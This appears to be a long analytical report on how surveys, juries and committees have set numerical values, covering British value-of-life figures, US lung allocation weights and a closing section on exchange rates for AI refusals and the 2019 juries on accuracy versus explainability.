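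The first step was to put a price on the injury. Respondents said how much they would pay for a certain and complete cure (£5,258 on average) and how much compensation would make up for having the injury (£33,746 on average). In theory, the right value for a small risk of injury lies between the two. For a person who gave these average answers, it is about twice the payment, or £10,516.

The second step was to compare the injury with death. Respondents imagined that they had been in a road accident and had to choose between two treatments. Treatment A carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and otherwise left them with the injury. Treatment B would restore them to normal health within days, but carried a higher risk of death, p. The interviewers looked for the value of p at which a respondent could not choose between them. At that point the two treatments are equally bad:

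0.001 × death + 0.999 × injury = p × death

It follows that death is 0.999 ÷ (p − 0.001) times as bad as the injury. The average answer for p was 0.041, or 41 in 1,000, which makes death about 25 times as bad. Joining the two steps gives

£10,516 × 24.975 = £262,637.

But this is the VSL of an imaginary person who gives the average answer to every question. Policymakers need the average of real people's VSLs, which can be very different from this figure. Suppose one respondent values the injury at £5,000 and would accept a risk of 101 in 1,000, while another values it at £15,000 and would accept only 11 in 1,000. Their VSLs are about £50,000 and £1.5 million, which average about £774,000. A researcher who averages their answers before calculating the VSL gets only about £182,000.

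The 167 interviews could therefore support very different figures. The ranges in the table come from two assumptions about how people's satisfaction rises with wealth.

| Way of combining the answers | VSL in 1997 prices |
| --- | --- |
| Calculation from the average answers | £0.26 million |
| Median of individual VSLs | £0.37 to £0.46 million |
| Mean of individual VSLs, without the two highest | £1.03 to £1.26 million |
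| Mean of individual VSLs | £2.74 to £2.98 million |

One of the two people left out of the third row had a VSL of more than £235 million, which alone adds more than £1.5 million to the mean of roughly 150 people. The means also leave out 16 respondents who would accept no extra risk of death, because their answers, taken literally, imply an infinite VSL.

Several of these rows can reasonably be defended. In economic theory, the mean is the right measure because it reflects what everyone together would pay. The median is what a majority vote would tend to produce, and extreme answers hardly affect it. Removing outliers is common practice, but here removing two people more than halved the result.

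The researchers preferred the means without the two outliers. Using four assumptions about wealth instead of two, and adding £65,000 for lost output and medical costs, they estimated £1.0 to £1.6 million. The medians gave about £0.5 million. The researchers told the transport department that any value from £0.75 to £1.25 million was consistent with their findings, and the department chose the midpoint, £1 million. This was about 10% more than its existing figure of roughly £900,000, which the survey could also have justified keeping because it was within the range.

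The method solved part of the original problem, since people were willing to pay about three times as much to avoid the 18-month injury as to avoid a milder one. The researchers then checked for consistency with a longer chain, which went from the milder injury to the 18-month injury and then to death. Consistent answers would have produced much the same VSL from both chains, but the longer chain gave a mean VSL about eight times as high. It was still 60% to 70% higher after the researchers removed 15 extreme answers.

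### Discussion groups and the price of a rail death

People found it easier to compare one death with another, and discussion groups did influence policy on these comparisons. In 1994 British Rail adopted the road figure of £715,330 for accidents over which victims had some control, such as falls from platforms, and £2 million, about 2.8 times as much, for accidents that threatened many people or people with no control. It based the higher figure on the judgement of experts, who had considered factors such as dread, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe.

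After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground asked its passengers whether deaths in a disaster should count for more than other deaths. In early 1994, researchers ran 30 groups of six to eight people who used both the Underground and cars. The groups discussed blame, control and responsibility, and then each member answered person trade-off questions alone.

Most participants did not think preventing deaths in disasters should be valued more highly. When the researchers suggested that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, 67% disagreed. Given a choice between two schemes that would prevent equal numbers of deaths, 46% preferred to prevent small accidents and 23% large ones. This was partly because participants doubted whether money could prevent rare and unpredictable disasters, even though they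 had been told that both schemes would work equally well. Their preference therefore reflects both their values and a guess about effectiveness, as the NICE Citizens Council's division of credits did.

The groups gave the Underground more priority when they compared it with the roads. Among their members, 41% put preventing Underground deaths first, 15% put preventing road deaths first, and the rest thought the two equally good. On average, they valued preventing one Underground death as much as preventing 1.51 road deaths.

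That ratio later fell from 1.51 to 1.16 because the researchers changed how they averaged the same answers. Suppose half of a group counts an Underground death as two road deaths, and the other half counts a road death as two Underground deaths. The group is evenly divided, but the average of the two ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which suggests a preference for the Underground. If the researcher compares the deaths the other way round, the same average suggests a preference for the roads. To avoid this problem, the researchers gave each person's more valued death a score of 1 and the other a fraction of 1, then divided one average score by the other. In this example the result is 1, which correctly shows no overall preference.

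London Underground had meanwhile kept the £2 million figure, on the researchers' advice. In 1998 a further study of 130 people, in groups of four or five, put the value of preventing a rail death at 0.83 times that of preventing a road death. After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people, the Health and Safety Executive commissioned a follow-up to see whether the crash and its news coverage had changed people's views. Since 2003 road and rail have used the same value for preventing a death, which Jones-Lee and Spackman attribute to this series of studies.

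So members of the public who had discussed the issue helped to remove a premium that experts had introduced. The questions suited them better than the earlier ones because they didn't have to think about money or tiny probabilities. But the groups supplied only a ratio, and the railways still used the base figure from road safety.

The railways also apply a legal multiplier that did not come from a survey. A 1949 court ruling about a death in a coal mine requires a company to make a safety improvement unless the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the benefit. As a rule of thumb, railway inspectors used a multiplier of 1 to 2 for small risks, 3 if an accident could have wider social consequences, and 3 to 10 where individuals already faced a high risk. At a multiplier of 3, a company may have to spend up to three times the VSL to prevent one expected death. A multiplier of that size affects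 the required spending far more than whether the Underground ratio is 1.16 or 1.51.

### The dispute over the 1997 figure

Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at Bristol, and Ian Waddington, a software engineer, think Britain should abandon the VSL. In *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value* (2019), they object that the VSL depends on the opinions of 167 people and on a method the surveyors invented themselves. They argue that the survey's own data prove the two-injury chain invalid, and that the official figure therefore has no basis in evidence.

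The survey team defended its work in Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2015), *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of prevented fatality"'*. Thomas and a colleague published a rebuttal, two of the team replied, and Thomas and the same colleague answered again, all within a year.

The critics are right that the two chains' results differ too much to give confidence in the method. But Jones-Lee and Spackman explain that the recommended range came from the shorter chain, which used one injury, and that the longer chain was only a check. The failed check suggests that the VSL depends on which injury the researchers choose as the link. This weakens the case for the method, but it does not show that £1 million was too high or too low.

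Thomas and Waddington would replace the survey with a calculation called the J-value. It estimates how much a safety measure would raise a group's life expectancy, and the most the group could reasonably pay before the loss of income outweighed the extra life. J is the actual cost divided by that maximum, and a measure fails the test if J is above 1. For example, a measure that costs £3 million when the maximum is £2 million has a J of 1.5, so it fails.

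Spackman's *Review of the J value literature* for HSE concluded that the values produced by the J-value method were not a sensible alternative to those that governments already used. Neither side is neutral, since Spackman has often worked with Jones-Lee and Thomas helped to develop the J-value.

The J-value depends on a judgement that a safety measure is worth what it adds to life expectancy, although Thomas and Waddington call their method "fully objective" because it uses actuarial and economic data. By their figures, a British 40-year-old can expect about 42 more years and an 80-year-old about nine. Reducing each person's risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 therefore adds about a day and a half to the younger person's life expectancy and eight hours to the older person's. Under this method, protecting a group of younger people would justify far more spending than protecting a group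 of older people from the same danger. Many people would accept that and many would not, but the J-value is calculated without consulting them.

### A value for each year of life

*A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020) lists the figures that the British Treasury then recommended: £1.6 million for preventing a death, in 2010 prices, and £60,000 for a year of life or a QALY. All of these figures derive from the 167 interviews of 1997.

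Using the value of a statistical life (VSL) can lead to the opposite decision from using the value of a life year. At £60,000 a year, ignoring discounting and inflation, saving someone with 40 years to live is worth £2.4 million and saving someone with ten years to live is worth £600,000. The VSL is £1.6 million in both cases. Life years give the higher figure for people with more than about 27 years to live, so a department that mainly protects children will justify more spending with life years, while one that mainly protects older people will justify more with the VSL.

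The Treasury's £60,000 is also well above the £25,000 to £35,000 that NICE now normally allows for a QALY. This means the same gain in health can justify more spending when it comes from a safety measure than from a drug. The gap is not necessarily a mistake, because the two figures measure different things.

Chilton and colleagues looked for a better figure in existing research and found values for a year of life ranging from £216 to £230,113. They concluded that none was reliable enough for policy and recommended a new survey with a broadly representative sample. They would keep the chained method, with intensive piloting, although they acknowledge concerns that it magnifies people's uncertainty and creates extreme answers. The Covid-19 pandemic then delayed commissioning of this work.

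TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* describes the willingness-to-pay method behind the road figure as unchanged since 1997. The government raises the figure each year for inflation and economic growth, which had brought it to about £2 million by the early 2020s. Adjusting it this way assumes that people's willingness to pay for safety grows as fast as average income.

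### Wages, older people and public protest in the United States

American regulators take their value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly from wages. If workers get $1,000 a year more for jobs with an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the implied VSL is $10 million. This method has the advantage of using real decisions with money at stake. However, Jones-Lee and Spackman point out that it assumes workers know the risks of their jobs and that markets, more than unions, determine their pay. The method also leaves out everyone without a paid job.

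Finkel and Johnson object to how regulators use wage studies and surveys. Both methods measure how individuals trade small amounts of money against tiny risks to themselves. Regulators then apply the results to a different kind of decision, in which a whole society spends tens of millions of dollars or more to prevent hundreds or thousands of deaths. Gavin Mooney had a similar reason for telling jurors to think as citizens. This objection is probably the best argument for asking a deliberative body about the VSL, even if the body could not produce the number alone.

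Wages can't be used to estimate what retired people would pay to reduce their risk of death, yet many of the deaths that air pollution rules prevent are among older people. In an alternative analysis of President George W. Bush's Clear Skies plan, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the value of a statistical life (VSL) 37% lower for people over 70 than for younger adults. It based the reduction on how values varied with age in Jones-Lee's 1982 British survey.

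Groups representing older people and environmentalists attacked the lower value placed on older people's lives as a "senior death discount". In May 2003 Christie Whitman, who led the EPA, announced that the agency would not use age-adjusted values in its decisions. The protest led the agency to drop the lower value, but its standard value of a statistical life (VSL) stayed the same.

The protesters objected to valuing older people's lives less than younger people's. Their demand for equal treatment implied a ratio of exactly 1 between the two values, so they did not need to propose a different percentage or show that the British survey was unreliable. This ratio is therefore unusually easy for the public to supply through protest or comment. Equal treatment does not determine the VSL itself, since $4 million for everyone and $10 million for everyone are equally fair by this standard.

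Whether a valuation treats people equally also depends on whether it counts deaths or years of life. If preventing any death is worth £1.6 million, each remaining year of life is valued at about £38,000 for a 40-year-old and about £179,000 for an 80-year-old. If every year is valued the same, preventing the 40-year-old's death is worth more.

Survey respondents do not always want every death to be valued equally. Studies in *Annexe 4* found that people would pay more to prevent the deaths of rail passengers than of trespassers. One study put the value of preventing a death in a public fire at more than five times that of preventing a drowning, although most of this gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for how likely people thought each kind of death was. A government that followed such answers closely would have to publish a lower value for preventing a trespasser's death than a passenger's,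 and could expect protests like those the EPA met in 2003.

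## Community weights for allocating donor lungs in the United States

The organisation that allocates donor lungs in the United States asked patients, doctors and others what weights its formula should use, and it used several of their answers almost unchanged. British officials, by contrast, asked people what they would pay for safety, then chose one figure from a wide range of results.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules that determine which patient is offered a donated organ first. Its lung committee consists of transplant professionals and some lung transplant recipients.

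### From ranked classes to one score

Until March 2023 the rules sorted lung patients into 36 classes by distance, age and blood type. Everyone in a higher class came before everyone in a lower one, however ill they were. One of the boundaries was 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital, so a patient at 249 could get an offer ahead of a much sicker patient at 251.

Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, set out the replacement, a composite score from 0 to 100. Each patient gets a rating on each attribute, such as urgency, and the score is a weighted sum:

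score = (weight for urgency × rating for urgency) + (weight for survival × rating for survival) + …

A patient who rates 75.6 out of 100 for urgency gets 18.9 points if urgency has a weight of 25%.

Ranked classes let the committee put distance first without stating how many miles a day of life was worth, but adding the factors into a single score required it to state that trade-off. Alcorn (2020), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*, separated the ratings, which depend mostly on data, from the weights, which depend on values. For example, data can show how few donors suit a patient with blood type O, but people have to judge how much being hard to match should count relative to being a child. Alcorn argued that patients are as capable of making that judgment as doctors.

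The old rules also weighted different factors, but implicitly. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) looked for the composite score that most closely reproduced the old order of patients. For adult donors, distance made up 81% of that score. Medical priority, which combined urgency with survival after transplant, made up 10%, blood type 5% and age 4%.

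### The exercise of August 2020

From 4 August to 1 October 2020, anyone who registered could take part in an online exercise to weigh six attributes:

- medical urgency;
- survival after transplant;
- biology that makes a patient hard to match (blood type, height and antibodies against many donors);
- being under 18;
- having donated an organ in the past;
- efficient placement, which mainly means short journeys.

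The OPTN promoted it to hospitals, professional societies and patients' groups, and 196 people responded. According to the OPTN (2020) summary of the results, 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included relatives and donors. 9% worked for organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, and only 5% were members of the general public or "other". Only about ten of the 57 people in the patient category were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of them lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

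Participants answered individually and could leave comments. They were not a random sample, and they did not question witnesses or deliberate together as a jury would. The committee held the joint discussion afterwards.

Most groups put children and survival near the top, urgency and biology in the middle, and efficiency and past donation at the bottom. Staff of procurement organisations ranked biology lowest and gave more weight than other groups to efficiency and past donation. The OPTN suggested this was because past donors already had priority for kidneys and because hard-to-match patients may require sending samples across the country for testing. Because the groups differed, the overall average depended partly on how many people from each group signed up.

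### Turning comparisons into weights

The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), and participants compared the six attributes in 15 pairs.

A smaller example with three attributes shows the arithmetic. Suppose a participant thinks that childhood is twice as important as urgency and five times as important as efficiency, and that urgency is four times as important as efficiency. Each row of the table compares one attribute with the other two.

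| | Childhood | Urgency | Efficiency | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Childhood | 1 | 2 | 5 | 57% |
| Urgency | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| Efficiency | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |

Multiplying the three numbers in each row and taking the cube root gives 2.15, 1.26 and 0.37. Dividing each result by their total, 3.78, gives the weights.

These answers are slightly inconsistent, because twice four is eight and the participant said five. To measure this, multiply each number in a row by the weight of its column, add up, and divide by the row's own weight. For childhood that is

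(0.5695 + 2 × 0.3331 + 5 × 0.0974) ÷ 0.5695 = 3.025.

Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of attributes. Dividing the excess over 3 by 2 (one less than the number of attributes) gives 0.012. Random answers about three attributes average about 0.58 on this measure, so the consistency ratio is 0.012 ÷ 0.58 = 0.02. Analysts usually accept a ratio of up to 0.10.

Suppose another participant gives the same first and last answers but says that efficiency is three times as important as childhood. This participant has ranked childhood above urgency, urgency above efficiency, and efficiency above childhood, which is contradictory. The method still produces weights of 29% for childhood, 41% for urgency and 30% for efficiency, which look as plausible as the first set. But the consistency ratio is 1.06, no better than for random answers, and urgency gets the largest weight although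 the participant called childhood twice as important.

The Analytic Hierarchy Process has no standard form, so someone has to decide which answers to exclude and how to combine the rest. *Measuring patients' priorities using the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Schmidt, Babac and colleagues, 2016) therefore tested different consistency limits and ways of combining answers.

### Exchange rates

The committee's members had also done the exercise. To show them what the percentages meant, staff calculated exchange rates, which state how much of one attribute makes up for a given amount of another. The OPTN (2020) record of the committee's meeting on 21 October gives the rates for distance. The table shows how many nautical miles closer to the donor another patient would have to be to cancel out each advantage. (The new rates apply to longer journeys, by air.)

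| Advantage | Old policy | Community's weights | Committee's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day less to live without a transplant | 1.2 | 27.2 | 47 |
| One more day of life after a transplant | 0.6 | 29.5 | 16.9 |
| Blood type O instead of AB | no comparable figure | 1,645 | 1,985 |
| Antibodies against 99.99% of donors instead of none | 0 | 3,275 | 3,960 |

Under the old policy, a patient with 99 days to live would lose the lungs to one with 100 days who was two miles closer. Under the committee's weights, the patient with 100 days would have to be more than 47 miles closer to get them. In both new sets of weights, being a child counted for more than any distance within the country.

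One member found the rates unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had come with numbers. This is a serious criticism of AHP, because it came from an expert who did not recognise their own preferences when these were applied to patients. The member suggested something closer to a discrete choice experiment. Staff had considered one but decided that such experiments work less well with patients. That is debatable, since the Australian jurors completed 18 choices between imaginary patients, though not always consistently.

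The rates also showed a disagreement about survival. Under the community's weights, one day less of survival on the waiting list counted about as much as 0.9 extra days after a transplant. It counted as much as 2 extra days under the old score and 2.8 according to the committee's answers.

Part of this gap came from the exercise's wording, which defined survival as living through the first year after a transplant. Most recipients live that long. Many participants, however, wrote comments about longer survival, and committee members said they too would have answered differently if asked about the long term.

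### What the committee argued about

The committee discussed the pairs one by one and took informal polls. Thirteen of 15 members put childhood ahead of urgency, although only about half of patients under 18 live five years after a lung transplant. Their main argument was "fair innings", the idea that a 50-year-old has already had years of life that a 14-year-old has not. One member could not see why a 17-year-old with cystic fibrosis should come before a 19-year-old with the same disease who was expected to live longer. Another replied that a 17-year-old would usually be competing with much older adults.

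Ten of 15 members wanted to give past organ donors no priority. Kidney donors seldom need a lung, and if they do, the donation did not cause the need. One member asked why donating an organ should earn more credit than adopting a child.

The committee planned to repeat the exercise after these discussions. Its weights were 29% for urgency, 13% for survival and 31% for childhood, still far from the community's.

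### Simulations and the final weights

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, then simulated the effects of different weights. The first round of simulations included weights close to the committee's. For the second round, *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) compared six sets of weights with the old rules, using patients on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. Four of the six sets show the pattern.

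| Ratio of urgency to survival | Weight on efficiency | Deaths on the waiting list | Deaths within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules | – | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| 1:1 | 10% | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| 1:1 | 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| 2:1 | 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |
| 2:1 | 20% | 247 | 23.9% | 245 |

Every new set of weights prevented at least 155 deaths on the waiting list, and the best set prevented only 49 more than the worst. Most of the gain therefore came from abandoning the old classes, which put heavy emphasis on distance, and any of the proposed sets would have achieved it.

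The committee chose equal weights for urgency and survival and 10% for efficiency.

| Attribute | Community | First simulation, close to the committee's weights | Adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | about 25% | 28% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | about 25% | 14% | 25% |
| Hard-to-match biology | unclear | 17% | 15% |
| Childhood | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| Past donation | about 12% | 4% | 5% |
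| Efficiency | 10% | 6% | 10% |

On urgency, survival, childhood and efficiency, the committee moved from its own figures to the community's. Miller and Alcorn also use the simulations to support equal weights for urgency and survival, which they calculate gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. The margin must have been small. Waiting-list deaths and deaths within two years of transplant total roughly 1,447 for equal weights and 1,437 for the 2:1 ratio, a difference well within the variation between runs. Equal weights may do better over five years, which the simulation did not cover. On the evidence it had, though, the committee made the same value judgement as the community, accepting 29 more deaths on the waiting list so that more lungs would go to people likely to live long with them.

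The committee gave past donors a weight of 5%, less than the community's 12%. It reasoned that very few lung transplant patients are past donors, that a 12% weight would leave less for other factors, and that the urgency rating already accounts for any harm donating did to a patient's health.

The briefing is inconsistent about the weight respondents gave to biology. Its figures for the other five attributes leave about 8% for biology, but it also says that respondents gave biology about 40% and considered it the most important attribute. In any case, the committee relied on modelling for this attribute. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that a weight above 10% for blood type risked putting patients with types A and AB at a disadvantage, and the registry's simulations suggested that about 5% would come closest to equalising patients' chances.

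Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, concludes that the weights became "design features" in an optimisation exercise more than statements of values. This description fits blood type better than it fits the choice between urgency and survival. For blood type, the goal of equal chances was settled, so modellers could search for the weight that achieved it. But modelling cannot determine how many deaths on the waiting list to accept in exchange for longer survival after transplant.

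### The adopted weights applied to two patients

The committee also began measuring survival over five years after transplant instead of one. This addressed the community's comments, but it also changed how days of survival before and after transplant were weighed against each other. Urgency and survival each carry up to 25 points, but urgency covers 365 days and survival now covers 1,826. On average, one fewer day of survival on the waiting list therefore counts as much as five more days after transplant. That ratio favours urgency more than the committee's original ratio of 2.8 or the community's 0.9. The ratios are not fully comparable, because patients' survival differs by more days over five years than over one.

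The average hides a good deal too, because the committee used a curve for urgency:

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) ÷ 24,

where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant. For someone with 30 days, losing one more day is worth about 13 days of survival after transplant. For someone with 300 days, it is worth about 1.2.

The same formula shows how much priority children have. A 15-year-old who can expect to live 300 of the next 365 days gets 0.8 points for urgency and 20 for being under 18. An adult who is identical except in age and urgency would rank higher only if they could expect to live less than about 20 days. Participants in the 2020 exercise could have agreed or disagreed with this comparison much more easily than with "20%".

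### Whether 196 volunteers were enough

A committee member asked whether fewer than 200 people could represent the community. Staff answered that the exercise was not a formal opinion survey, that informed participants mattered more than a large sample, and that people could still comment on the proposal itself. Alcorn had said in advance that the majority's view would not bind the committee, which had to comply with federal law.

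This is a good defence of the exercise as a source of ideas for the simulations. The defence is weaker when the committee cites "the community" as a reason for specific weights, such as 20% or 10%, because nearly two thirds of the participants were professionals and anyone could have changed the result by recruiting more colleagues. People waiting for lungs had the most at stake and were hardly represented. Some patients who took part found the exercise distressing and told a committee member that they felt they were playing God.

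### After March 2023

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that in the first year, the rate at which patients died while waiting or were removed from the list because they had become too ill fell by 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the score from that of other changes, such as a larger supply of lungs, but every simulation had predicted that deaths would fall.

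The simulations had predicted considerably more transplants for patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors. Instead, their transplants fell from 646 to 601 in the first six months of the new policy, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy*. On 27 September 2023 the OPTN changed how many points each blood type receives, while keeping the weight for blood type at 5%. Oregon's commissioners had also made corrections after seeing their formula's results, but they moved treatments one at a time, whereas the OPTN published a rule that applied to every patient. The change did not fully solve the problem, and by 2025 the committee was proposing further help for type O patients.

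### The emergency change of 2026

The weights lasted just over three years. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the OPTN reported that organisations were bypassing the ranked list of patients for more lungs, and that the rise coincided with the new score. On 20 November the OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut all the others in proportion. Urgency and survival fell to 23.61% each and childhood to 18.89%. The OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the change should shorten journeys and put fewer hospitals near the top of each list, making the order easier to follow. The change took effect on 7 May 2026.

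Besides the change of five percentage points, the board replaced the distance scale, so the shift toward nearby patients was much larger than the percentages alone indicate. Under the old scale, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor lost 2.8 points compared with a patient at the donor's hospital. Under the new one, the distant patient loses 11.25. Suppose the distant patient can expect to live 30 days and the two are otherwise alike. Before the change, the nearby patient ranked higher only if the nearby patient had less than about 47 days to live. That limit is now about 133 days.

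The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, reports on its campaign page *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) that the lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the weights. According to the foundation, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation said the OPTN had not produced rigorous evidence of the problem or of the remedy's effectiveness, and warned that the change could harm type O patients and those with many antibodies.

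The board had a real problem to solve, because weights make no difference to patients if the organisations placing lungs skip them. In 2020, staff of procurement organisations, who have to make the offers, had wanted more weight on efficiency, and their answers may have reflected a practical problem that was hidden in the average. But a rise in skipping that coincides with the new score does not prove that distance caused it. The earlier simulations, which used the gentler distance scale, also predicted slightly more deaths on the waiting list with a 15% weight on efficiency than with 10% (269 against 260).

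This time the public could comment only after the change took effect, and the comment period ended on 3 July 2026. Shortly before the deadline, nearly 350 people had used the foundation's template letter, more than took part in the 2020 exercise. The change expires after 12 months, in May 2027, unless the board adopts or replaces it.

### Kidneys, livers and hearts

The OPTN planned to allocate other organs by composite score after lungs. Its 2020 plan put kidneys and pancreases next, then livers and intestines, and hearts in the last group. Weimer describes proposals for kidneys, pancreases and livers, but lungs still appear to be the only organ that the OPTN allocates this way. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) reports that the OPTN published a preliminary list of patient features for hearts after public comment in 2024 but had proposed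 no weights by early 2026. To compare the future heart score with its own method, the paper used a computer to find weights for the score.

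## Public input on numerical trade-offs and risk limits for AI

The lung committee had to weigh six attributes of patients who all needed the same operation. People ask an AI system for medical advice, computer code and help with a divorce, so its developer has far more trade-offs to settle, and usually settles them without stating a number. Three kinds of number would make those choices explicit:

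- a limit on risk, such as the highest tolerable chance that a system will help someone to kill many people;
- an exchange rate between kinds of error, such as how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer;
- weights among goals, such as accuracy, privacy and giving reasons.

Each of these is a value target, a number that specifies how much of one good a system should give up for another, or how much risk of harm is tolerable.

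### Turning an exchange rate into a rule for refusing

Suppose a user asks an AI system how much of a household chemical is dangerous. Most people who ask this want to keep a child safe, but a few want to hurt someone. Suppose also that the public judges a harmful answer to be nine times as bad as a needless refusal, and let p be the chance that answering would do harm. Answering has an expected cost of 9p. Refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p, because a refusal is needless only if the answer would have been harmless. The two costs are equal when

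9p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.10.

If one harmful answer is as bad as nine needless refusals, the system should answer when the chance of harm is below 10% and refuse when it is above. Suppose 1,000 requests each have an 8% chance of harm. Answering them all would produce 80 harmful answers, which are as bad as 720 needless refusals, while refusing them all would produce 920 needless refusals. At a 12% chance of harm, answering them all would produce 120 harmful answers, which are as bad as 1,080 needless refusals, while refusing them all would produce 880.

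If a harmful answer is k times as bad as a needless refusal, the system should refuse when the probability of harm is above 1 ÷ (1 + k). This cut-off is 50% when k is 1 and 1% when k is 99. Members of the public could supply k by answering a person trade-off question, without needing to know how the system works.

However, the ratio is useful only with a decent estimate of p. If a system estimates a 5% chance of harm for requests that turn out harmful 15% of the time, it will answer them all, even if a jury chose the ratio carefully. A single ratio also can't cover every request, because helping someone poison a relative is much worse than giving bad advice about a lawnmower.

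### Two British juries on accuracy and explanation

Two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 seem to have come closer than any other deliberative body to setting an exchange rate for AI. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned the juries with a patient safety research centre in Manchester because the government had asked the ICO for guidance on explaining AI decisions.

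Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), 451 people applied and the organisers chose 36, most of them recruited through a job website. The jurors roughly matched England's population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and their views on automated decisions matched those in a national survey. Each juror received £500.

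On the first two days, participants heard a statistician explain the trade-off between accuracy and explanations, a lawyer explain data protection law, a computer scientist argue for accuracy and a robotics researcher argue for explanations. They then spent two days on four scenarios, in each of which an organisation had to choose one of three systems. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* lists the systems' accuracy levels.

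| System | Accuracy | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: expert system | 75%, worse than human experts | Full: people can trace the reasoning from start to end |
| B: random forest | 85%, about as good as human experts | Partial: people can see which factors mattered, but not how |
| C: deep learning | 95%, better than human experts | None |

The jurors voted anonymously.

| Scenario | A | B | C |
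| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The two juries voted alike except on job applicants. Manchester's jurors split evenly, six for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose B.

For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys, jurors wanted a fast and correct decision, and thought a doctor could answer questions later. They noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came out. A few worried that doctors would lose their skills or follow the AI when it was wrong.

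Accuracy mattered less to participants in recruitment because they doubted that there is always one best person for a job, and because a rejected applicant could use an explanation to improve. They argued most passionately about offenders. Supporters of A thought an explanation would help an offender to change and help people to find bias in the data behind the decision. Supporters of C replied that police officers are biased too, and that a more accurate system would leave the public safer.

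When jurors answered general questions on the last day, none of the 36 wanted an explanation in every context, and only one thought AI should explain a decision that a human would not normally explain.

### What a vote among three systems reveals

Each vote puts a bound on an exchange rate. Out of 1,000 stroke patients, C gets 50 diagnoses wrong, B 150 and A 250. A juror who prefers C to A would rather avoid 200 errors than give 1,000 patients a full explanation, so to that juror an error is more than five times as bad as a missing explanation. A juror who prefers A to C thinks an error is less than five times as bad. (This treats all errors as equally serious and all explanations as equally valuable.)

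Thirty-one jurors put the ratio above five for strokes, and 15 put it below five for offenders. Jurors who chose B revealed less about how they valued full explanations, because they weren't asked for their second choice. Their votes show only that they considered an error less than ten times as bad as going without a partial explanation.

Suppose a hospital has to choose between a system that is 95% accurate and explains nothing and one that is 93% accurate and explains everything. For every 1,000 patients, the second makes 20 more errors but gives 1,000 more explanations, so the choice depends on whether an error is more than 50 times as bad as a missing explanation. The 31 votes for C can't settle this, because a ratio above five could be six or six thousand. The facilitators could have narrowed it down by lowering C's accuracy a point at a time until jurors stopped choosing it, much as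 those in Alberta raised the price of each drug until jurors refused to pay.

The accuracy figures also omit the most important trade-off in the refusal example. A system that is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000 may have missed 50 strokes or sent 50 healthy people for treatment, though those mistakes are not equally bad.

### Was there really a trade-off?

Some experts think accurate systems can also be explained, which would make the juries' question a false choice. The ICO admits it simplified the question to give jurors a clear choice, and may have overstated how accurate some systems are. Van der Veer and colleagues also accept that they assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. At three meetings with people who build, buy or oversee AI systems, participants suggested that the real obstacle to explanations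 was cost rather than technology.

The objection is a good reason not to cite the votes in defence of unexplained AI in hospitals, since the jurors would presumably have picked a system that was both 95% accurate and explainable if one existed. It is a much weaker reason to ignore the votes as evidence of what people value, because even a hypothetical choice can reveal priorities. In a survey of 170 doctors that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them to give up any accuracy for it. In the kidney scenario, 33 of the 36 jurors chose the system that gave no explanation, although 13 of the 36 thought an explanation was at least fairly important.

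*Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* (McGrath, 2021) interprets the juries' results as ambivalence and argues that they might have been different if jurors had considered other forms of explanation. That is possible, but jurors who want explanations and refuse to give up much accuracy for them are not necessarily ambivalent.

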